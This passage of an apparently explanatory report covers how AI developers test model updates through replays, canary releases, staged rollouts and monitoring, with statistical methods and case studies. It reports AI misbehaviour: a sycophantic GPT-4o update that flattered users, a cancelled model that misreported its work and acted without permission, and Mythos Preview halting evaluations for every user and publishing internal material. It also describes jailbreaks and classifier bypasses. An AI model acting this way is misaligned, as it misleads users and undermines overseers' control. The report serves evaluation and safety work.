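Some kinds of traffic never enter the sample. For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (a mode that keeps conversations out of a user's history), ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API and Codex traffic, employees' conversations and any conversation with an attached file. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, but people may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. Suppose the excluded traffic made up 40% of use and had five times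 the rate of some harm. The true overall rate would then be 2.6 times the rate in the sample, and sampling more conversations from the included group would not correct the error.

### Failures too rare to appear

If a failure occurs independently with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance that a sample of *n* conversations contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation that samples one million has a 9.5% chance of finding it at least once (*np* = 0.1). The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, a service with 100 million conversations a day.

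| Failure rate | Chance of appearing in 200,000 conversations | Chance of appearing in 1 million | Conversations needed for a 95% chance | Cases per day in use (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 86% | More than 99.9% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 18% | 63% | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 9.5% | 30 million | 10 |

OpenAI estimates that the lowest failure rate its experiments can detect in practice is about one in 200,000 messages. Even a failure that appears in the sample is useful only if a grader or auditor recognises it, and a single case among many false alarms is easy to dismiss.

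Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a filter that takes little compute selects 1% of conversations, which contain 90% of the cases of a 1-in-10-million failure. The failure would occur about 9 times per million selected conversations, so a replay of one million would almost certainly include it. Evaluators would multiply the failure rate in the replay by 0.01 to estimate how much these cases add to the overall rate. The company would need 100 million recorded conversations to select that million, and evaluators would still miss almost all of the other 10% of cases.

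Heavier sampling cannot help if none of the old conversations would trigger the failure. For example, a model might help design a pathogen only when an expert asks carefully planned questions. If no such expert had used the previous version, the model could pass a replay of any size. OpenAI therefore describes simulation as a supplement to red-teaming and other tests aimed at rare, severe harms.

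## Canary releases and small A/B tests

In a canary release, a small random share of users, such as 1%, receive the new version's replies while the rest keep the old version. This shows how people react to the new version, which shadow deployment cannot do because nobody reads the new version's replies. A/B tests work the same way, but companies more often use them to find out whether people prefer a change. The drawback of a canary release is that users receive any harmful replies the new version writes.

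### The procedure

Software assigns each user to a version at random, usually by computing a number from the account's ID and giving the new version to accounts whose numbers fall within a set range. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the update is probably the cause.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, uses the term "control" for the part of the service that keeps the old version. The control and the canary have to run at the same time because usage varies, for example between weekdays and weekends. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. A company that releases weekly can run each canary for several days, while one that releases 20 times a day has to finish each canary much sooner.

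Before the canary starts, engineers choose the metrics and decide how large a difference from the control will stop the release. Google suggests using at most a dozen metrics, chosen for how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Engineers also have to record each metric separately for the canary and the control. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1%, which is easy to miss. Google recommends setting absolute limits on the metrics as well, because the canary and the control often share databases and other systems, so a faulty canary can make the control worse too.

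If the canary crosses a limit, software can return everyone to the old version without waiting for a person. For ordinary software this can happen quickly. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes two canary tests at Netflix. One took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly, and the other took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some devices from playing them. Netflix's previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

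### Differences for language models

A server can count videos that fail to play, but it records a reply that encourages someone to stop taking their medication as a successful response. To count such replies, the company needs a grader to read the conversations, and the grader finds only the kinds of harm it is instructed to look for.

Each user also has to stay on one version for the whole test. Google warns that a canary's response to one request may change the user's next request, which may then go to the control. With a chatbot this would happen constantly, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input for the next one, and some products also carry information between conversations. If engineers assigned each message to a version at random, many of the old version's replies would build on text from the new one.

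Rolling back a model is less complete than rolling back ordinary software. It restores the old version, but the new version's replies remain in users' conversations, where they may still influence the model. People may also have already acted on those replies.

Averages can hide harm to a minority of users. Lindon and colleagues point out that an update could make the longest waits for a video longer without changing the average wait, so they compare the whole distribution of waits. A chatbot update might similarly raise the average rating by pleasing most users slightly, while seriously harming a few people in a mental health crisis. The company can look for this by comparing the worst-scoring conversations in each group, or by comparing conversations on sensitive subjects separately.

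### False alarms from daily checks

A standard significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the company looks at the result once, at a time fixed in advance. Staff who run a canary want to look every day and stop as soon as something seems wrong, and each look gives random variation another chance to cross the limit. In a two-sided test with equally spaced looks, the chance that a harmless update raises at least one alarm is about 17% with seven looks and about 25% with 20. Seven independent tests would give 30%, but the rate is lower here because each day's total includes the data from earlier days.

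More frequent checks raise more false alarms. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 A/B tests of identical versions and checked the results after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard statistical tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh note in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) that the false-alarm rate reaches 100% if the A/B test can run forever.

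Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. One kind keeps a running score, the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results would be if the update were harmful with how probable they would be if it had changed nothing. Suppose the canary and the control are the same size, and the company wants to detect a doubling of some harm. If nothing has changed, each new harmful conversation is equally likely to come from either group. If the rate has doubled, two-thirds of them come from the canary. The score starts at 1 and changes with every harmful conversation:

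- one in the canary multiplies the score by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3
- one in the control multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3

The company stops the release if the score reaches 20. If the update has changed nothing, the score's expected value after each case equals its current value, because ½ × 4/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, or 5%, however often the company checks the score.

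The score reaches 20 after an average of about 55 harmful conversations if the harm rate has doubled, and about 14 if it has risen tenfold. For a harm that began at 10 per 100,000 conversations, the tenfold case requires about 13,000 conversations in each group, or roughly three hours for a canary that handles 100,000 a day. Johari and colleagues average the score over many possible sizes of increase, so they don't have to choose one.

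*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) lists group sequential tests as another family. In these tests, the company plans a limited number of looks at the data and uses a stricter threshold at each. For seven daily looks, a threshold of about 1.3% at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

Sequential tests have controlled false alarms in simulations. Lindon and colleagues' test raised none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated checks after every 10 survey respondents and found that the false alarm rate of sequential tests stayed below 5%, while the conventional test's rate rose far above it. But a test of a harmless update may never reach the alarm limit, so the company also needs a rule for ending it. Lindon and colleagues stop when the data show, with the chosen confidence, that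 any difference is smaller than a tolerance set in advance.

### How many conversations a canary needs

If the true rate of some harm is *p*, the chance of finding no case of it in *n* canary conversations is about e^(−*np*), as in a replay. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a company that finds no case can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. The table applies this bound to an illustrative service with 100 million conversations a day, 100,000 of them in the canary.

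| Time in the canary with no cases | Conversations | Highest rate still plausible | Cases per day after full release at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 7 days | 700,000 | 0.43 per 100,000 | 430 |
| 30 days | 3 million | 0.1 per 100,000 | 100 |

These bounds assume that the grader never misses a case. If it catches 80% of them, the bound rises to 3.75/*n*.

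Most harms already occur at some low rate, and the company wants to know whether the update has raised it. To detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with a single test at the end, using the regression gate's 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, each group needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations. As in shadow deployment, detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000 takes about 186,000 in each of two equal groups, but a doubling from 1 to 2 takes ten times as many, about 1.86 million. A canary with 100,000 conversations a day needs about 2 days for the more common harm and 19 days for the rarer one. A company that ships weekly would have two more updates waiting by then.

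A larger control group shortens the wait. If the company grades enough of the old version's conversations to know their harm rate almost exactly, the canary needs only about half as many graded conversations as before. This cuts the 19 days to about 9, which is still more than a week.

The test also takes longer when users have several conversations each, because conversations from the same user are not independent. If each user has 10 conversations and the correlation between them is 0.05 (illustrative figures), the required number of conversations rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, from 186,000 to about 270,000.

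False flags from the grader can have a much larger effect. Suppose the grader catches 80% of real cases but also flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. When the real rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the rate of flags rises only from about 108 to 116. Detecting that rise takes about 2.2 million conversations in each group, 12 times as many as with a perfect grader. A company can avoid much of that extra sampling by having a more careful grader, or a person, check every flagged conversation in both groups.

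### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after a successful A/B test and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined changes including new ways to use feedback from users, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward during reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so this reward probably favored agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy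 worse, but had no evidence that this happened in general.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody had told them to look specifically for sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided not to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

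| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reaches all ChatGPT users of GPT-4o |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Staff monitor early use and feedback, and by Sunday see that the behavior is unacceptable |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the problem |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
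| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI publishes a first explanation |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |

OpenAI detected the problem about three days after the rollout began, and the rollback took another two days to complete. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The system prompt may have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's prompt, which included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI attributed the problem to the training changes and mentioned the prompt only as part of the fix. Because the company changed the prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old model on Monday, outsiders could not easily separate the effects of the two changes.

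### Why a larger canary would not have helped

OpenAI's A/B tests used ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI had trained the update using the same kind of ratings, so the test partly measured how well the training had worked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models may exploit quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without giving better responses. Such a model will do well in any test based on those evaluators' preferences.

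A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct a metric that rewards the fault. Suppose 80% of ratings for the old version are positive and 81% for the new one. With 1,000 ratings in each group, the difference is only about 0.6 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 in each group, it is about 5.6 standard errors, which looks like overwhelming evidence for launching even if the fault raised the ratings.

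With a suitable metric, a very small canary might have been enough. If a grader had found sycophancy in 5% of the old version's replies and 10% of the new version's (again illustrative), grading about 340 replies from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the change. OpenAI's small group of test users could easily have generated that many replies.

The sycophancy in this update was also unusually obvious. VentureBeat quoted Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, as saying that GPT-4o had attracted attention because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A subtler version might have passed the A/B test just as easily and drawn far fewer complaints after release.

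### Whether OpenAI's revised process has worked

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence against the update is only qualitative. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, it had also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

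OpenAI later added the sycophancy measurements that were missing in April 2025, including in A/B tests. In the system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI reports that its main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures come from OpenAI's own graders.

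Related problems took longer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update that cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%, so the previous version gave about three to five times as many. OpenAI created new test sets with that update, including one for emotional reliance. In May, it had said its research on this was not yet part of the release process.

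Emotional reliance later increased despite the new tests. When OpenAI's researchers checked their deployment simulations, they found that its rate had risen from 12.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. By the formula above, a canary would have needed only about 73,000 graded replies from each version to detect that rise. OpenAI has not said whether it ran such a comparison before the full release, or whether it saw the increase and considered it acceptable.

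A stranger fault lasted through several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Complaints that the model was overfamiliar prompted an investigation, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word asked colleagues to include it. They found the increase but did not consider it alarming. Use of the word grew further with GPT-5.4, and the company then traced it to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", and the habit had spread to replies that did not use the personality. GPT-5.5 had the same habit because its training began before OpenAI found the cause.

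The goblin mentions did little harm, but their cause resembled that of the April 2025 failure. In both cases, a reward changed the model's behavior in a way that no release metric tracked, and people noticed the change before the tests detected it. A canary that counted the word could have detected a 175% increase almost immediately if the word was common enough.

The best evidence that a model's behavior can now block its launch came in September 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped the model, which was planned for October. It was less lazy than its predecessor, but it did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it sometimes acted without asking permission. Users might well have liked a model that finished more of their work, so this was the kind of tradeoff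 OpenAI had misjudged in 2025.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, attributes the cancellation to poor results on alignment tests, so the cancellation is not evidence that OpenAI's A/B tests have improved. Jackson also argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous model. Astra 6.1 was a new named model, and there is less public evidence about smaller updates. OpenAI has announced at least some of those, as promised. The Decoder reported on a change to GPT-5.2 Instant that Sam Altman described as "not a huge change".

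### Harms that canaries miss

A canary that lasts a few days cannot detect harms that take weeks to develop, such as emotional dependence. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI and MIT had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month to study its effects on emotional well-being, according to The New York Times. OpenAI said in its first statement on the GPT-4o update that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

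A longer canary would help, but a company that ships weekly would replace the version before a month-long canary finished. It could instead keep a small random group of users on one older version for several months while everyone else receives the updates. A difference between the groups would show the combined effect of all the updates since the split, but not which update caused it. The users held back would also miss improvements, so the company would still need to give them urgent safety fixes.

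Attackers may not be in the sample. Suppose that 50 people in the world have the skill and intent to misuse a new capability, each with one account. A canary release to 1% of accounts has a 61% chance of including none of them. Even if one is included, a few days may be too short to find a way around the model's safeguards. After the full release, a single attacker can publish a working jailbreak for thousands of others to copy, so the rate of misuse in the canary is a poor predictor of the rate a month later.

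Ordinary users also need time to discover what a new version can do. In the first days they mostly give it the same tasks they gave the old one, and some rate a change highly because it is new. Both effects make early results a poor guide to later use.

### Telling people they are in a test

Users in a canary release take a risk for the benefit of everyone who gets the update later, and they may not know it. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update even when it reached all users, because it expected the change to be subtle. Someone who knew their chatbot had changed might have taken its sudden praise for a business plan less seriously, and might have reported the change. Disclosure is most important for people who rely on a chatbot for health advice or emotional support.

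Telling only the canary users that they are in a test would bias the comparison, because they would look for differences, try the new version on unusual tasks and perhaps rate it more generously. The company can avoid most of this by telling both groups that they may be in a test without saying who has which version. It can publish what it changed once the test is over. Users who don't want to take part should be able to opt out before the random assignment, so that the remaining groups stay comparable.

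Another option is to tell users which model they are talking to only if they ask. In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive conversations to a different model partway through. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the chatbot would tell users which model was active when asked. Few people are likely to ask, so their answers should have little effect on the comparison between models, but the policy helps only those who already suspect a change.

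The volunteer testing that OpenAI promised after the sycophancy case gives clearer consent. But volunteers probably know more about AI than most users and are less likely to be in distress, so a company still needs a random canary afterwards. It could exclude minors and people who have shown signs of a crisis from that canary. This would protect them during the test, but the company would not learn how the update affects them, so it would have to rely on simulated users and clinical experts before releasing the update to them.

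## Staged rollouts: widening access step by step

In a staged rollout, a company limits who may use a new version and what the version may do, then relaxes the limits in steps. The users in an early stage are usually people the company trusts or can easily talk to, rather than a random sample as in a canary release, so a low rate of problems may reflect who the users are and not how safe the version is. The two methods work well together because a company can begin each stage with a canary release to a random sample of the people it admits.

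### Ways to divide the stages

A typical rollout starts with staff, then adds volunteers, vetted partners and finally everyone else. Staff can describe a fault precisely, and the company can usually read their sessions. Volunteers bring more varied tasks and have agreed to take the risk. Vetted partners matter mainly for dangerous capabilities, because the company can check who they are and restrict their use of the model by contract.

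Developers can also stage a rollout by what the model is permitted to do. A company might first let a version chat, then let it use tools such as web search, and finally let it act on its own for hours. Bad advice in a chat does damage only if a person follows it, whereas an agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting files. Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026) announced the general release of Claude in Chrome, which lets the model operate a web browser, long after the public could chat with Claude. Each new permission needs its own tests because good behavior at one level is weak evidence about the next. A model can look aligned in chat tests and still misbehave in agent tasks.

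Staging by region limits how many people a fault can reach. It works better for server faults than for behavioral faults, because a version that behaves well in the first region's language may behave worse in the next region's languages.

### Setting the soak period

A soak period is the minimum time a version must stay at one stage before moving to the next. AWS (2021), which calls it "bake time", describes typical values for its own cloud software. In each group of regions, a new version first runs on a small part of the service for at least an hour, handling at most 10% of requests. The first region has little traffic, and the version stays there for at least 12 hours. The second has heavy traffic, so customers are likely to use all the new code. The version then stays in each later group of regions for two to four hours, and the whole process takes four or five business days. AWS makes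 the early waits longer because engineers are still building confidence in the version.

People may not use the changed feature during the waiting period after each stage, so AWS also requires a minimum number of events, such as 100 requests to a particular function. Software holds back the next stage while an alarm is active and reverses the release if one goes off during the waiting period. Teams avoid starting releases at night or on weekends, and many also avoid Fridays, because engineers then take longer to respond. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached all its users on a Friday. AWS lets urgent fixes move faster only after very experienced engineers have reviewed them, and keeps other changes to a minimum in the meantime.

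Waits of a few hours would be too short for many of the harms a language model can cause. A rough minimum is

soak period = *n*/*c* + *d* + *r*

where *n* is the number of conversations needed to detect the harm, *c* is the number per day at that stage, *d* is how long the harm takes to appear after someone starts using the version, and *r* is the time reviewers need. Suppose that *n* is 186,000, as for the canary that had to detect a doubling from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000. If a stage has 50,000 conversations a day, the harm takes three days to appear and the review takes one day (illustrative figures), the soak period is 3.7 + 3 + 1, or about 7.7 days. A company that updates weekly would have the next version ready before then.

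Before each stage begins, the company should write down its conditions for advancing to the next one and treat missing data as a reason to wait. The conditions might include a minimum number of conversations of the riskiest kinds, a limit on the rate of each harm, and a successful practice rollback. A serious, unexplained user report should also stop the version from advancing, even if every metric looks good.

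### Mythos Preview and the staff stage

Anthropic's 2026 release of its Mythos models is a well-documented example of staging by trust. Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Before letting staff use it widely as an agent, Anthropic restricted the first usable version to a small group for 24 hours and ran about a dozen sets of tests. One set replayed a week of prompts that employees had given to coding agents. Anthropic found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals in the tests, and wider staff use began on February 24.

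The 24-hour hold missed the model's worst behavior. Later use by staff exposed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In another case, it posted an employee's internal material on a public web page.

Anthropic gives three reasons why its testing missed these behaviors. Its automated auditor had difficulty simulating very long sessions, a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work, and the one-day limit led testers to focus on the most blatant failures. The worst behaviors were also rare, so testers would have needed many more transcripts to find them.

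The staff stage was useful because Anthropic monitored it and adjusted the model's training in response. But the company's own systems were exposed to the risk in the meantime, and some outside pilot users had also received the early versions.

### From selected partners to everyone

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first group had roughly 50 partners. On June 2, the company added about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, and each new partner had to meet its security requirements before getting access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) reports that AWS offered the model in only one US region, and only to organisations on an approved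 list.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group reached the model on launch day through a contractor's environment, by guessing its web address. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems. A company that limits a rollout stage to trusted users therefore has to check who is actually using the model, as well as whom it has approved.

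On June 9, nine weeks after the partner release, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Anthropic had since added classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

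Only a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards. Neither announcement gives a threshold the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell from them what changed.

The partner stage had shown what Mythos Preview could do with real software. The partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and they gained time to repair some of them before similar models became widely available. But the stage revealed much less about general use:

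- The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, so they produced little evidence about how the model would treat, for example, a user in distress.
- Anthropic monitored partners' requests but didn't block the ones its classifiers flagged. The partners therefore had no blocking classifiers to get around, and the stage could not show how well such classifiers would withstand attack.
- The public received a newer model than the one the partners had been using. Partners got their own version of it, Claude Mythos 5, on the same day.

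Anthropic tested the new safeguards separately. An outside bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. By June 12, three days after the release, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

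The government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models, including several of its own, could find the same vulnerabilities. But the withdrawal cut off every user for more than two weeks. A company that might have to restrict access by country or nationality should build a way to check users' location or nationality before release.

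Access to some capabilities has never widened to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the model, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.2. Anthropic also sets different permissions for different user groups. In June, it planned to give selected biologists Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed but its cybersecurity safeguards kept.

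### Three changes to Claude Code

The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026 show how hard it is to trace problems when changes overlap. Three changes were involved, and Anthropic reversed all of them before publishing its explanation on April 23.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Days | Affected users | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | People who kept the default | Less intelligent work |
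| Bug that deleted old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | People who returned to a session after an hour's idleness | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Limit on reply length | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, though most users kept the default. The tests had detected the loss in intelligence, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind it.

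The second change was meant to save computing power. Anthropic caches a processed copy of each conversation so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every turn. After an hour of inactivity, the copy has expired, and resuming a long session uses a noticeable share of the user's allowance. Deleting the old reasoning once at that point would have reduced the computation needed to resume. Instead, a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step was deleted, and the model continued without a record of why it had chosen its approach. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

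The third change was a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but it also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It went live on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users received a new model and a new system prompt together.

### Why the faults looked like a general decline

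Between March 26 and April 7, one user might have had reduced effort, another the memory bug, and a third both. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have had neither problem. Users who compared their experiences would have disagreed about what was wrong, or whether anything was. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

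Some outside measurements were more informative than others. The head of the security company TrustedSec reported a 47% drop in code quality. Veracode, another security company, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode compared models, so its results show little about the effects of the changes to Claude Code.

A user's audit of 6,852 session files was more informative. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the user, Stella Laurenzo, found that Claude had started editing code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both findings fit the faults Anthropic later described.

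Staff could not reproduce the memory bug at first, partly because many of them used a version of Claude Code built for testing new features. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One affected how messages queued and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

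The length limit had also passed Anthropic's internal tests. When Anthropic later ablated the system prompt, it used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop in one of many evaluations can be chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error, but the same result in two models makes chance less likely. The line was also easy to remove, so the company didn't need strong evidence to remove it.

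Anthropic said it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and restrict model-specific instructions to the model they were written for. It also promised soak periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less intelligent, but the postmortem doesn't say how long the soak periods will be. That promise also depends on staff recognising which changes are risky, and they had regarded the change that contained the memory bug as an efficiency improvement. AWS avoids this problem by rolling out changes to settings in stages, as it does with changes to code.

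### Separating changes and waiting long enough

A company can identify the cause of a fault more easily if it staggers its changes. If three changes each run alone for a week, testing takes three weeks, but the company can link a new symptom to one change. It could instead test all three in the same week by randomly assigning users to each change separately, which creates eight groups. Each change would reach half the users, so the company could still estimate its effect. This takes more planning, and the company would need more data to detect harm that occurs only when two changes are combined. Anthropic could have avoided some confusion on April 16 by releasing Opus 4.7 with the old prompt and adding the length limit later.

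Staff should use the public build for their ordinary work, with the same settings and servers as customers. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will do this. But the display change hid the memory bug even in public builds, so a company also needs a few test machines with no experiments running, and tests that leave sessions idle.

A soak period has to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear. A one-hour soak could not have caught a bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. A soak of several days would have included many resumed sessions, and the company could have compared how often the cache failed in the old and new versions. That comparison would probably have exposed the bug sooner than complaints about forgetfulness did. Faults in automated work can take longer to notice, and one user quoted by InfoQ said a drop in quality might become visible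 only three tasks later. Harms that build up over weeks, such as emotional dependence, take too long to appear for any practical soak period to catch them.

### What staging misses

Early users differ from later ones in ways that keeping a model at an early stage for longer cannot correct. Employees know how to phrase a request and when to distrust an answer, and they often do similar work. Partners using a model under contract have reasons to behave well. Adding volunteers with different languages, ages and levels of skill helps only partly, because few of them are likely to be in distress.

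Misuse grows with access because more attackers can reach the model. Suppose a million people use a new model on its first day, and one in a thousand spends an hour trying to defeat its safeguards. Together they spend 1,000 hours, about as many as went into Fable 5's bug bounty. A company should expect new jailbreaks soon after each large increase in access and have staff ready to respond.

Frequent updates leave little time for each version to soak. Claude Code went from version 2.1.158 to 2.1.165 in a single week, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). If each version had to soak for a week, about seven would be waiting at once. AWS handles this by letting a new version enter the first stage as soon as the previous one moves to the second. But if a company updates a model weekly and has three limited stages of a week each, four versions are in use at once, and the public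 gets every fix three weeks late. When a fault appears in the third stage, the two newer versions in the earlier stages probably have it too.

Some products let users delay updates. Anthropic offers a stable channel of Claude Code that is typically about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. A week's delay could have protected users from the length limit, which lasted four days, but not from the other two faults, which lasted 15 and 34 days. The stable channel also cannot delay changes Anthropic makes on its own servers.

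All of these methods assume that the company can withdraw a version. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safety filters and keep running that version after the developer releases a better one. The developer can still stage access before publication, for example by offering the model through an API for several months. Once the weights are public, the developer can warn users and publish a corrected version, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

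## Monitoring a model continuously in production

Some faults get through every stage of a rollout, so the company has to find them while everyone is using the model. Production monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use, so it can also detect problems that no update caused, such as a new jailbreak. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops run by a US government standards center. They found no trusted standards for what to measure or how often, and one participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

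### The parts of a monitoring system

Monitoring starts with a random sample of each day's conversations, which graders label for every kind of harm on the company's list. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for graders, measures the miss rate (the share of misbehavior that a grader labels harmless) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless behavior that it flags). The company should also have its graders regularly relabel a fixed set of stored conversations, because otherwise a change in a grader can look like a change in the model.

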